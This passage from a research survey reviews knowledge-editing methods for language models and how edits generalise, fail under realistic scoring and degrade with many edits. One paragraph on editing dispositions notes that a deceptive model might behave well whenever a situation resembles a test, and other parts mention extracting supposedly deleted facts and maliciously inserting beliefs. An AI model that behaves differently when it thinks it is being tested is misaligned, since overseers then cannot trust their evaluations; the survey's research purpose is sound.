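Guo and colleagues also trained probes on the edited models' internal states. Early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits to causally traced components, and represented it least after lookup edits. But changes to late layers cannot affect earlier ones, and the researchers chose the lookup layers because the sport becomes readable there, so some of this difference follows from how they selected the components. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because the researchers didn't use that format to select components.

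These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, since causal tracing was again a poor guide to where to edit. But they also show that the choice of location can affect how well an edit carries over to other formats, even if editing almost any location works on the original prompt.

The lookup layers for sports work for athletes in general, so they meet the first test for a relation mechanism. It is unknown whether they meet the second, because the experiments tested whether the models retained the sports of other athletes but not whether they retained other facts about the edited athletes, such as nationality. If the same layers also look up nationalities, they are a good place to edit many kinds of fact but are not specific to any one relation.

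### Several forms of one rule

A rule such as the formula for the geometric mean applies to every pair of numbers, so editing it comes closer to editing a whole relation. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each written as a formula, a description and a numerical instance. One edit changes the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a + b), so the answer for 16 and 9 goes from 12 to 5.

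They traced each form by adding noise to the subject, here "geometric mean". In GPT-J, the effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions but in layers 13 to 15 for instances. It also peaked later for instances in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their method, DMLE, therefore uses MEMIT twice, once on early layers to update the formula and description together and once on middle layers to update the instance.

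DMLE did much better than MEMIT. In GPT-J, it scored 84.9% for consistency across the three forms, compared with 11.3% for MEMIT, and 59.2% for applying the rule to numerical instances, compared with 23.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because MEMIT edited each form independently and received the average score.

| Edit | Qwen2-7B: instances | Qwen2-7B: consistency | Llama-3-8B: instances | Llama-3-8B: consistency |
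|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form independently | 39.9% | 19.6% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| All three forms, same layers | 50.6% | 82.5% | 35.5% | 42.3% |
| All three forms, traced layers | 63.9% | 84.9% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
| DMLE | 64.6% | 87.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |

Editing all three forms, even in the same layers, produces about nine-tenths of the gain in consistency. The choice of layers matters more for numerical instances, where it adds 13 points in Qwen2-7B and 5 in Llama-3-8B.

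Even this smaller gain may not depend on where the model stores instances. All three forms have the same subject, so their keys at the subject's last token should be similar, and Dong and colleagues showed that one matrix cannot return different values for the same key. Moving the instance to any other group of layers would reduce this conflict. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by editing instances in a separate block not chosen from the traces, but none of their variants does.

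DMLE treats the rule's name as the subject and writes each form of the rule as another fact about it. It can change a rule more consistently than MEMIT, but the traces point to layers shared by 200 different rules and provide no evidence that any part of those layers is specific to one rule.

### A structure that covers the whole relation

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to editing with a known relational structure, but only in small models trained from scratch on synthetic data. The 27 models, each with about 206 million parameters, learned eight family relations among 10,000 invented people in 1,000 families. For half of the families, the researchers left out every fact about who is whose father or mother, though a model could infer these facts from the other relations.

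All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones. Success depended mainly on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Every model failed when weight decay was weak, and some still failed when it was stronger, though others reached nearly perfect accuracy.

To see what distinguished the successful models, Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix M_r for each relation r such that

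sᵀM_r o ≈ 1 if the fact (s, r, o) is true, and 0 otherwise

where s and o are the model's vectors for the two people. This structure is called bilinear because the score is linear in each vector separately. For example, let Anna be (1, 0) and Ben be (0, 1), and let the matrix for "husband" be [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Then AnnaᵀM Ben is 1, so Anna's husband is Ben. The transposed matrix gives BenᵀMᵀAnna = 1, so it represents "wife". Multiplying two matrices combines their relations, so the product of those for "husband" and "mother" gives "father".

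In a model that had inferred the missing facts, the fitted matrices identified the right person with over 95% accuracy in the middle layers, and their transposes and products worked as expected. In a model that had failed to infer them, accuracy stayed low, often near the one in three expected from guessing within the right family. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues did poorly in both models, so a failure of that method doesn't rule out a regular structure of another kind.

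The researchers then changed one woman's husband at a time by fine-tuning the output matrix of a single MLP layer. The edit itself nearly always worked in both kinds of model, but it carried over to implied facts, such as who the new husband's wife is, only in the successful models. The bilinear structure may explain this, because AnnaᵀM Ben and BenᵀMᵀAnna are the same number, so a change that makes Ben Anna's husband also makes Anna Ben's wife.

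Across models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices explained 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over. However, the models fall largely into two groups, which can produce such a high figure even if accuracy predicts little within each group. Weight decay may also have improved both without one causing the other. Kim and colleagues fitted the matrices from outside the model and did not test whether changing them would change its answers. They suspect that particular attention heads implement the matrices, but did not test this.

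Edits carried over best in layers 1 to 4, but the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9, where the fitted matrices worked best. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Kim and colleagues suggest intervening while the model is still forming the representation.

Each matrix applies to all people and to one relation, so it describes a relation mechanism better than anything the other edits are based on. But it isn't yet a component that an editor could change, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain such matrices. They doubt that one kind of structure covers all the knowledge in such a model.

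## How edited models behave beyond the edited prompt

In Kim and colleagues' most successful small models, when an edit gave a woman a new husband, the model also named her as his wife. Edits to large pretrained models rarely carry over to other facts so consistently, even when the model reproduces the edited fact almost without error.

### One edit and its consequences

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Buenos Aires. To be consistent, the model should then change some of its other answers and keep the rest.

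| Prompt | Before | After | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris | Buenos Aires | the edit itself |
| La Tour Eiffel is in the city of | Paris | Buenos Aires | another name for the subject |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France | Argentina | an implied fact |
| The main language of the Eiffel Tower's city is | French | Spanish | two steps, edited fact first |
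| The tower named after Gustave Eiffel is in the city of | Paris | Buenos Aires | two steps, edited fact second |
| The famous iron tower in Buenos Aires is the | no clear answer | Eiffel Tower | the reversed relation |
| The Eiffel Tower is made of | iron | iron | another relation of the subject |
| The Louvre is in the city of | Paris | Paris | the same relation for another subject |

An edit leaves some of its consequences unspecified. For example, the Eiffel Tower was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, and an edit that moves the tower to another city doesn't specify whether the event moves too. A reasonable test has to avoid such questions.

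A mechanism for "is located in" takes a landmark and supplies a place, so it doesn't have to work in reverse. If an edited model fails the reversed question, that is therefore weaker evidence against an edit to that mechanism than if it fails when the prompt uses another name for the tower.

### Facts that follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from questions like these. They wrote rules for 54 relations by hand, for example that siblings have the same mother. They evaluated only edits that worked on the direct question, and used only test questions where the model knew the relevant facts before the edit.

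Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, which trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into edits, averaged 38% to 66% correct across the different kinds of question, depending on the model and the set of facts. When questions used another name for the subject, at least 86.8% of answers were correct in every setting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL on the harder questions.

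| Method | Implied facts | Two steps, edited fact first | Two steps, edited fact second | Other relations of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Some of the implied facts reverse the edited one. For example, if an edit gives someone a new sibling, the new sibling's own siblings should include that person. Later papers disagree about which kind of question is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) names two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) names implied facts. In this table, the hardest kind depends on the method.

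Edited models have particular difficulty with implied facts when the subject of the edit is well known. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on implied facts was 53.8% when the edited facts were chosen at random but 5.5% when they were about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on an edit when its subject is popular.

In a sample of 200 wrong answers per model, models edited with ROME gave the old answer only 20.5% to 27% of the time. The other answers were unrelated or avoided the question with words like "unknown". If the edit had simply failed to reach separately stored facts, the old answers would probably have survived more often. However, the sample also includes questions whose answers should have stayed the same, where the old answer would have been correct and so could not appear among the wrong answers.

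### Two-step questions

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested models on questions that depend on chains of two to four facts, such as where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. They edited up to four facts in each chain and used only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. A model passed if it answered any of three versions of the question correctly.

After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the chained questions, down from 40.5% before editing. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the facts and correctly answered 7.0% of the chained questions. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy on these questions after ROME rose to 19.9%, about half of what the unedited model achieved.

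The unedited score may slightly overstate how well the model connects facts. For real facts, the training text may link the first and last items in a chain directly, which lets the model skip the steps between them. An invented chain has no such text, so some of the drop may come from losing this shortcut rather than from a fault in the edit.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the chains fail. For example, after an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model might be asked which country the tallest building in the world is in. It has to identify the building before it can look up the location. Because the prompt doesn't contain the words "Burj Khalifa", a representation of the building forms only in the middle of the network. If ROME has changed layer 5, that layer has already run by then,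 so the edit never takes effect. When the model writes out its reasoning, the name appears in the text and can trigger the edit, which may explain the improvement in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

To get round this, He and colleagues wrote the same fact into several layers of GPT-J. The first two result columns show accuracy on two-step questions, and the last shows the share of neighbouring facts in CounterFact for which the model still preferred the true answer.

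| Edited layers | First fact edited | Second fact edited | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results fit the explanation, since editing early layers works better for the first fact and late layers for the second. The six-layer edit's success is less convincing because, when the second fact is edited, the right answer to the two-step question is "Spain", the same answer the edit wrote into the model. A model that answered "Spain" to almost anything would do well. When the first fact is edited, the right answer differs from the edited object, and six layers did slightly worse than layer 5 alone. Only 17% of neighbours were preserved, so much of the apparent reasoning could be over-generalisation.

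Other results show the same gap between recall and reasoning. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), ROME edits to GPT-2 XL scored 61.5% on single questions but 12.5% on chains. A method that edits a circuit of components instead of one layer reduced the gap from 49 points to about 25. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports the gap both when facts are supplied in the prompt and when they are edited into the weights, and finds it larger in smaller models.

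*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best competing method on 200 MQuAKE chains, using Llama-3-8B, with a larger advantage on longer chains. But a chain counted as solved if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. Park and Jo tried RippleEdits on diffusion models. Their corrected version of MEMIT left accuracy on implied facts unchanged, but the comparison used only nine edits in one model and eight in the other.

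### Passing without a relation mechanism

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With this method, the original seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 82.5% on randomly chosen facts, compared with 48.7% for ROME. Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores the edits in an outside memory. The model splits a question into steps and checks each provisional answer against that memory. MeLLo did much better on the chains than any of the weight edits. Both approaches improve results on the tests that a relation-level edit should pass, although neither changes how the model processes a relation.

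An editor could also get a model to pass by fine-tuning it on the tower's new city, its new country and the language spoken around it, one fact at a time. The model would then answer every row of the table correctly without connecting the facts to one another. The joint method tested on MQuAKE partly does this, because it also edits the other changed facts in a chain. Correct answers about consequences that the editor never trained the model on are better evidence, though a prompted model can get those right as well.

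A failure is more informative, but only about the edit. Someone might claim to have changed the tower's location by editing a part of the network that handles all questions about location. If the model still places the tower in France, either the claim is wrong or the model handles cities and countries separately. The failure doesn't show that the unedited model lacks a relation mechanism. ROME isn't designed to use one, so we would expect its failures whether or not such a mechanism exists.

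### Scoring with the right answer supplied

Reported success rates often overstate how well editing works, even for the edited fact itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the overstatement to teacher forcing, in which the scorer feeds the model the correct answer while testing it.

Suppose "Buenos Aires" consists of two tokens and the edited model still outputs "Paris". The scorer marks the first token wrong, then adds "Buenos" to the prompt and has the model predict the next token. Almost any language model would continue with "Aires", so the edit scores 50% even though the model would never have produced "Buenos Aires" by itself.

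Yang and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with ordinary question answering, where the model continues from its own output and decides when to stop. They assembled 19,249 questions from three existing datasets and edited each model only on those it had got wrong. Average success fell from about 96% in conventional tests to 38.5% for six methods on Llama-2-7B. That average includes GRACE, which scored only 1.2%, and ROME, which scored 58.5%. Success also fell on CounterFact, from 96.5% to 55.7% across three models, so the new questions alone can't explain the difference.

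They also changed the scoring one part at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in an added memory.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, correct tokens supplied | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
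| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

For ROME, the supplied tokens account for 8 points and the fixed answer length for 23, but these shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. With bare questions, the supplied tokens made a difference of only 2 points, while letting the model stop by itself lowered the score by 48.

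Many of the failures in the last row begin after the model has given the right answer. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating his name. The repetition makes this a bad answer for a user, but it isn't evidence that the edit failed to change the fact.

*Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older scoring, which measures accuracy with the correct earlier tokens supplied to the model. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model write up to 20 tokens and looking for the answer among them.

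### Many edits in a row

A developer who wants to keep a model up to date would have to edit it repeatedly. After 1,000 successive edits, Yang and colleagues measured an average success rate of about 10% with their realistic scoring. Fine-tuning reached 40.5%, but ROME and MEMIT were at 0.2% or below. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, the first 20 edits had lost much of their effect once the model had received 100.

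Liu and colleagues, in their analysis of sequential locate-then-edit methods, explain the collapse by how far the weights move. They distinguish three ways of computing the next update:

- History-agnostic methods protect only the original memories. ROME and MEMIT work this way by default.
- History-regularised methods, such as AlphaEdit, also protect the keys of earlier edits.
- Batch-equivalent methods, which the paper introduces, choose each update so that the result matches a single joint edit of all the facts so far.

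Suppose a layer has a single weight, every key is 1, and the original memories contribute 9 to the denominator of the update. In the worst case, the output is 1 below its target before each edit. The tenth update then adds 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 with a history-agnostic method and 1/(10 + 9), or about 0.05, with a history-regularised one. For the batch-equivalent method, the shortfall is measured with the original weights, and the total change after t edits is t/(t + 9).

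| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues prove the same pattern for full matrices. If keys and shortfalls stay below fixed limits, the size of the weights can grow at most linearly, logarithmically or up to a constant, respectively. These worst-case bounds stop being useful close to collapse, when the shortfalls grow along with the weights. The match with a joint edit is exact only for a single layer, or for several layers edited independently.

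MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still had a 91.3% success rate after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000.

Lee and colleagues' experiment fits this analysis, although their edits weren't successive. They computed edits to 700 facts separately in 12 languages, then added the edits together. With MEMIT in Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was zero in every language. When each calculation also accounted for the keys from the other languages, as a joint edit would, accuracy in English was 66.4%.

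### Preserving everything else

Unrelated facts can change even when the weights stay stable. After those 10,000 batch-equivalent edits, Qwen3-8B kept its original answer on only 8.8% of the CounterFact prompts whose answers should not have changed. The figure was already down to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits, while scores on general benchmarks had barely fallen.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for damage that no prepared list of questions would reveal. They add random noise to the vectors of the subject, the relation words or the whole prompt, and run the same noisy input through the model before and after editing. They measure stability by the cosine similarity between the two final vectors. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL, 99.6% had succeeded, but average similarity was only 0.68. Adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on noisy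 prompts raised the average to 0.70.

It's hard to say how bad a similarity of 0.68 is. A noisy prompt doesn't express any particular fact, so it has no correct answer for the edit to change. And if the noise is slight, the edit should still apply, as it should to a rewording, yet any change counts as damage under this measure.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) presents a fine-tuning method meant to protect unrelated facts. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer, regardless of how the probabilities of other answers change. KLOD stops rewarding further increases once the new answer reaches a chosen probability, 85% in the main experiments. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. For example, if the unedited model gives "Paris" 80%, "Lyon" 15% and "Buenos" 5%, the ideal result is 85% for "Buenos", 12.6% for "Paris"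 and 2.4% for "Lyon", which preserves the old ratio between "Paris" and "Lyon". A third term keeps the model's predictions within the prompt unchanged.

The 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B all changed one MLP matrix in layer 22. LocFT-BF, an earlier fine-tuning method, edits the same matrix. The last column gives the average score on five tests of general ability, which was 62.1% for the unedited model.

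| Method | New answer | Rewordings | Original answers kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for new answers and rewordings use the correct answer's tokens, and they report results without this help separately. KLOD is a large improvement, but it still changed more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same, and its edits carried over to fewer rewordings. When they edited layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B instead, KLOD did better than LocFT-BF on rewordings too, but kept only 29.5% of the original answers.

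These losses are much smaller on ZsRE, a second dataset where the questions whose answers should stay the same have little to do with the edits. There, LocFT-BF kept 51.2% of Llama-3-8B's original answers and KLOD kept 86.5%. The batch-equivalent edits to Qwen3-8B also kept more on ZsRE (37.2%) than on CounterFact (8.8%). CounterFact's questions are mostly about neighbours such as the Louvre, which share the edited relation and the old answer. Thousands of edits to single facts may therefore add up to an unintended change to whole relations. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Llama-3-8B already got 26% of the ZsRE answer tokens right before any edit, compared with under 1% for CounterFact's invented facts, so the ZsRE edits required a smaller change.

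## What follows for editing as a safety or correction tool

How much such failures matter depends on the edit's purpose. A developer might want to correct a wrong fact, remove dangerous or private knowledge, or change a disposition such as a tendency to deceive users. Each use needs a different kind of assurance.

### Correction, removal and changes of disposition

A correction has to work for the questions people normally ask, without making many other answers worse. An edited model that names a company's new chief executive in 95 of 100 ordinary conversations is better than one that always names the old one, and users can report the remaining errors. The side effects vary widely between models. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that a single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, but raised that of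 the three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 only from 9.46 to 9.59.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that tests of editing usually replace a true answer with a false one instead of correcting an error, and that earlier work found errors easier to introduce than to fix. Yang and colleagues, however, tested edits only on questions that the model had answered wrongly. Corrections also become harder to test as models improve, because the remaining errors concern harder questions, for which reliable test data is difficult to collect.

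Removing knowledge requires more. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argue for deleting private or dangerous information from the weights themselves. Training a model to refuse leaves the information in place, and filtering the training data means expensive retraining. Their standard is strict: a deletion fails if the answer is among a small number B of candidates that someone can extract from the model. If B is ten and one candidate is a person's real phone number, a caller needs at most ten attempts. A good deletion method minimises

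AttackSuccess@B + λ · Damage

where the first term is the share of facts that someone can recover within B candidates, the second is the harm to the model's other knowledge, and λ is the weight given to that harm. The right value of λ depends on the application. Patil and colleagues found that facts which an edit had supposedly deleted often remained recoverable, and that no single defence worked against every method of recovery.

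Changing a disposition is harder still. A tendency to deceive has no subject token to supply a key, and the change has to hold in situations the developer hasn't thought of. Tests are also less informative, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever a situation resembles a test. There may not be a single disposition to edit. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that language models simulate many speakers with different beliefs, and that the context determines which one the model imitates. If so, an edit made with one prompt could change one speaker and leave the others unchanged.

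### From varying locations to unreliable edits

The argument against relying on edits has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can test every prompt, so confidence about untested prompts requires knowing what causes the model's answers.
2. The cause appears to differ from fact to fact.
3. Therefore, an edit's success on tested prompts doesn't carry over to other prompts.

The first premise is too strong for corrections. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from the questions users ask, and the edited model answers all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the edit fails on fewer than one in a thousand such questions, even without knowing how the edit works.

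However, Yang and colleagues found much lower scores under realistic conditions, so the sample has to resemble real use. Random sampling also helps little with removal, because someone looking for a home address will choose the prompts that work best. For dispositions, the sample would have to include the situations in which the model behaves differently, and the developer may not know what they are. The first premise is much more plausible for these two uses.

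The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from causal traces, which peak in different layers for different facts. This doesn't rule out a mechanism shared at a coarser level. Suppose the country of Paris enters the residual stream at layer 5 and the country of Marseille at layer 17, and a head in layer 20 copies both to the end of the prompt. The MLP traces of the two facts would peak in different layers, but switching off that head would affect both. The relation heads in Pythia-2.8B show that many facts can share parts of the path even if other parts vary.

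Holmov and colleagues found that, at a still coarser level, the edits themselves have something in common. They collected edits to 3,000 CounterFact facts from ten relations and used them to train a single mask, which sets some of the weights in an edited matrix to zero. They trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and otherwise keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. They then applied the same mask to edits it hadn't been trained on.

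Across three models and two editing methods, the mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer and restored the preference for the old answer in 68% to 82% of facts outside its training set. The mask can't have memorised the old answers to these facts, so the models must still have contained them. Keeping the mask active during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, and the drop was similar across relations.

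The proposed explanation is the strength of the signal that an edit writes. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 directly to the answer's logit, compared with a baseline of 0.13. Attention in later layers responds disproportionately to this signal, while later MLP layers process the original fact much as before. On this account, ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than overwrite them.

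This shared mechanism belongs to the editing methods, not to any relation. For example, all ROME updates to a layer use the same matrix C, which may partly explain why they depend on the same weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the unedited model finds a city's country. But it does show that very different facts can have something in common that tracing individual facts wouldn't reveal.

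Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because ROME can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. The result on an untested prompt then depends on whether the prompt triggers the override. An editor can partly predict this by calculating how much the prompt's key overlaps with the edited key. Because the editor added the override, the editor understands what produces the new answer better than what produced the old one.

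This defence of editing is reasonable for corrections but weak for removal, because an override that works on most prompts still leaves the old fact in the network. It also doesn't apply to dispositions unless someone can find a key that is active in every relevant situation.

### Judging an edit by its behaviour

Developers could judge a model edit by whether the edited model passes its tests, as they do with many software patches. But programmers can usually also read a patch and see which inputs reach the changed lines. In an edited model, every token of every prompt passes through the changed matrix, so developers have to rely more on tests.

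Standard tests may not be enough to show whether an edit has worked. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models then confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the researchers made the edit with the negated statement instead, the models still answered "English" to the ordinary prompt. All nine methods failed in this way, and all did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

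Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the name to the new answer, and that the words between them have little influence. This fits how ROME and MEMIT take their keys from the subject. Liu and colleagues compare the shortcut to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an input makes a network give a chosen answer even though the input's meaning stays the same. Editing and adversarial attacks both search for the smallest change that produces the desired output, and nothing in either method favors changes that reflect what the sentence means.

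Some of the failure may come from the models rather than the edits, because language models often handle negation badly. A fair test would therefore compare edited facts with facts the model learned in training. In a small model that Hase and colleagues trained, which had never learned what "not" means, editing barely changed how far the probabilities of statements and their negations violated the rules of logic (the average error was 0.22 before and 0.23 after). Still, anyone judging an edit by behaviour alone would want to know about such failures, but most benchmarks don't include cases where the new answer would be wrong for the edited subject and relation.

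Localising mechanisms could make edits more dependable, as it did when Guo and colleagues edited the layers that look up athletes' sports. Hase and colleagues, whose study compared traces with edits, also think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually. They tested short English prompts on models of up to six billion parameters, and caution that the results may not extend to larger models or other kinds of knowledge. They add that better methods would help people who want to insert harmful beliefs into a model.

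### When the right result is undefined

An editor who understood a model completely might still not know what it should output after an edit. Suppose an edit moves Paris to Italy. The city's official language could stay French, because the edit didn't mention it, or become Italian, because that is Italy's official language. A mechanism for "is located in" would give the editor more control over the model's answer, but the editor would still have to decide which answer is right.

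Hase and colleagues treat model editing as belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should respond to new information. For example, if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible addresses and little reason to prefer one. More radical edits have consequences that nobody can list. If the moon were made of cheese, it would be unclear whether the Apollo missions had brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

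The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose every raven seen so far is black, and only one object in the world remains unobserved. Learning that this object is a green apple settles that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unobserved, the same apple is almost no evidence. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same edit and both be rational, but a test with one fixed set of correct answers would mark one of them wrong.

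The right level of confidence for an edited fact is also unclear. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and editing the probability may not change the wording. Current methods don't aim for a justified level of confidence in either form. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL gave the original facts an average probability of only 0.045, while ROME raised the probability of the false replacements to 0.87.

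To find out how far edits fall short when the right answer is known, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world with explicit dependencies between relations. A person's place of education, for instance, influences their occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which calculates

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

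where the sum runs over all schools the person may have attended. With invented numbers, suppose 70% of school A's graduates are politicians and 10% are film producers, while 10% of school B's are politicians and 60% are producers. If someone attended B with a probability of 95% and A with 5%, the chance that they are a producer is 57.5%. If an edit reverses the two probabilities, it drops to 12.5%, and the chance that they are a politician rises from 13% to 67%. The model's answer about their occupation should therefore change too.

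The researchers edited the model by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP output matrices. The edits always succeeded, and answers about other people barely changed. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also suggest a deeper reason is that predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text never requires a model to revise its beliefs, so a few more steps of the same kind of training may not draw on any ability to do so.

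The problem is easier if a developer treats the model as a database rather than as something that has beliefs. The developer can then specify which answers should change and which should not, and take responsibility for keeping them consistent. This is workable for updating the name of a company's chief executive, but much less so for changing a fact on which thousands of others depend.

### Whether facts are the right target for alignment

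Editing has attracted interest among people who want to make advanced AI safe. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the ROME paper one of the most influential in prosaic alignment, the effort to align AI systems built with current methods. It adds that many people in the community were surprised by ROME's limitations.

The case against editing facts for this purpose would hold even without those limitations. Suppose a chatbot tends to talk users into bad investments, and its developer perfectly removes everything it knows about one fraudulent fund. The chatbot still has the tendency, so it could recommend another fund, invent one, or learn about the original from a document in the prompt. To prevent this by editing facts, the developer would have to list every fact the chatbot could misuse, including those it could work out from others. A more relevant target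 would be whatever produces the tendency, such as the chatbot's goals or how it makes decisions.

This seems right for dispositions, but removing knowledge can still be useful. Someone who asks a model for dangerous technical details gets less help if the model no longer has them, whatever its goals are. Hase and colleagues write that editing, in its most ambitious form, would control a model's beliefs about moral values and worthy goals as well as facts. It is unclear whether methods designed for subject, relation and object could do this. Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness are not encouraging, because edits at randomly chosen heads often worked about as well as edits at heads chosen by localization.

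### Keeping facts outside the weights

According to Hase and colleagues, Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that language models are neither knowledgeable nor editable enough to serve as repositories of facts. They recommended alternatives to editing the weights, such as updating a store of documents that the model consults when it answers. Hase and colleagues disagree and consider editing necessary because developers should be able to control individual beliefs in a model.

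Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) presented an early system of this kind, SERAC, in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. SERAC stores edits in an explicit memory and uses the relevant ones to adjust the original model's predictions. Of the methods they tested on question answering, fact-checking and dialogue, only SERAC did well on all three.

An external store has a clear practical advantage for corrections, since a person can read an entry, check its source and delete it if it is wrong. It also removes the need to find a location in the network to edit. But the system still has to identify which questions an entry applies to, and the model's own knowledge may conflict with what it retrieves. *K-Edit* (2025) points to other drawbacks. An edited model can replace the original without changes to the surrounding software, whereas a retrieval system may need a database and several calls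 to the model for each question. These extra steps make answers slower and can alter the model's behaviour on tasks other than question answering.

An external store can't replace editing when the goal is to remove a fact. The old fact stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the store.
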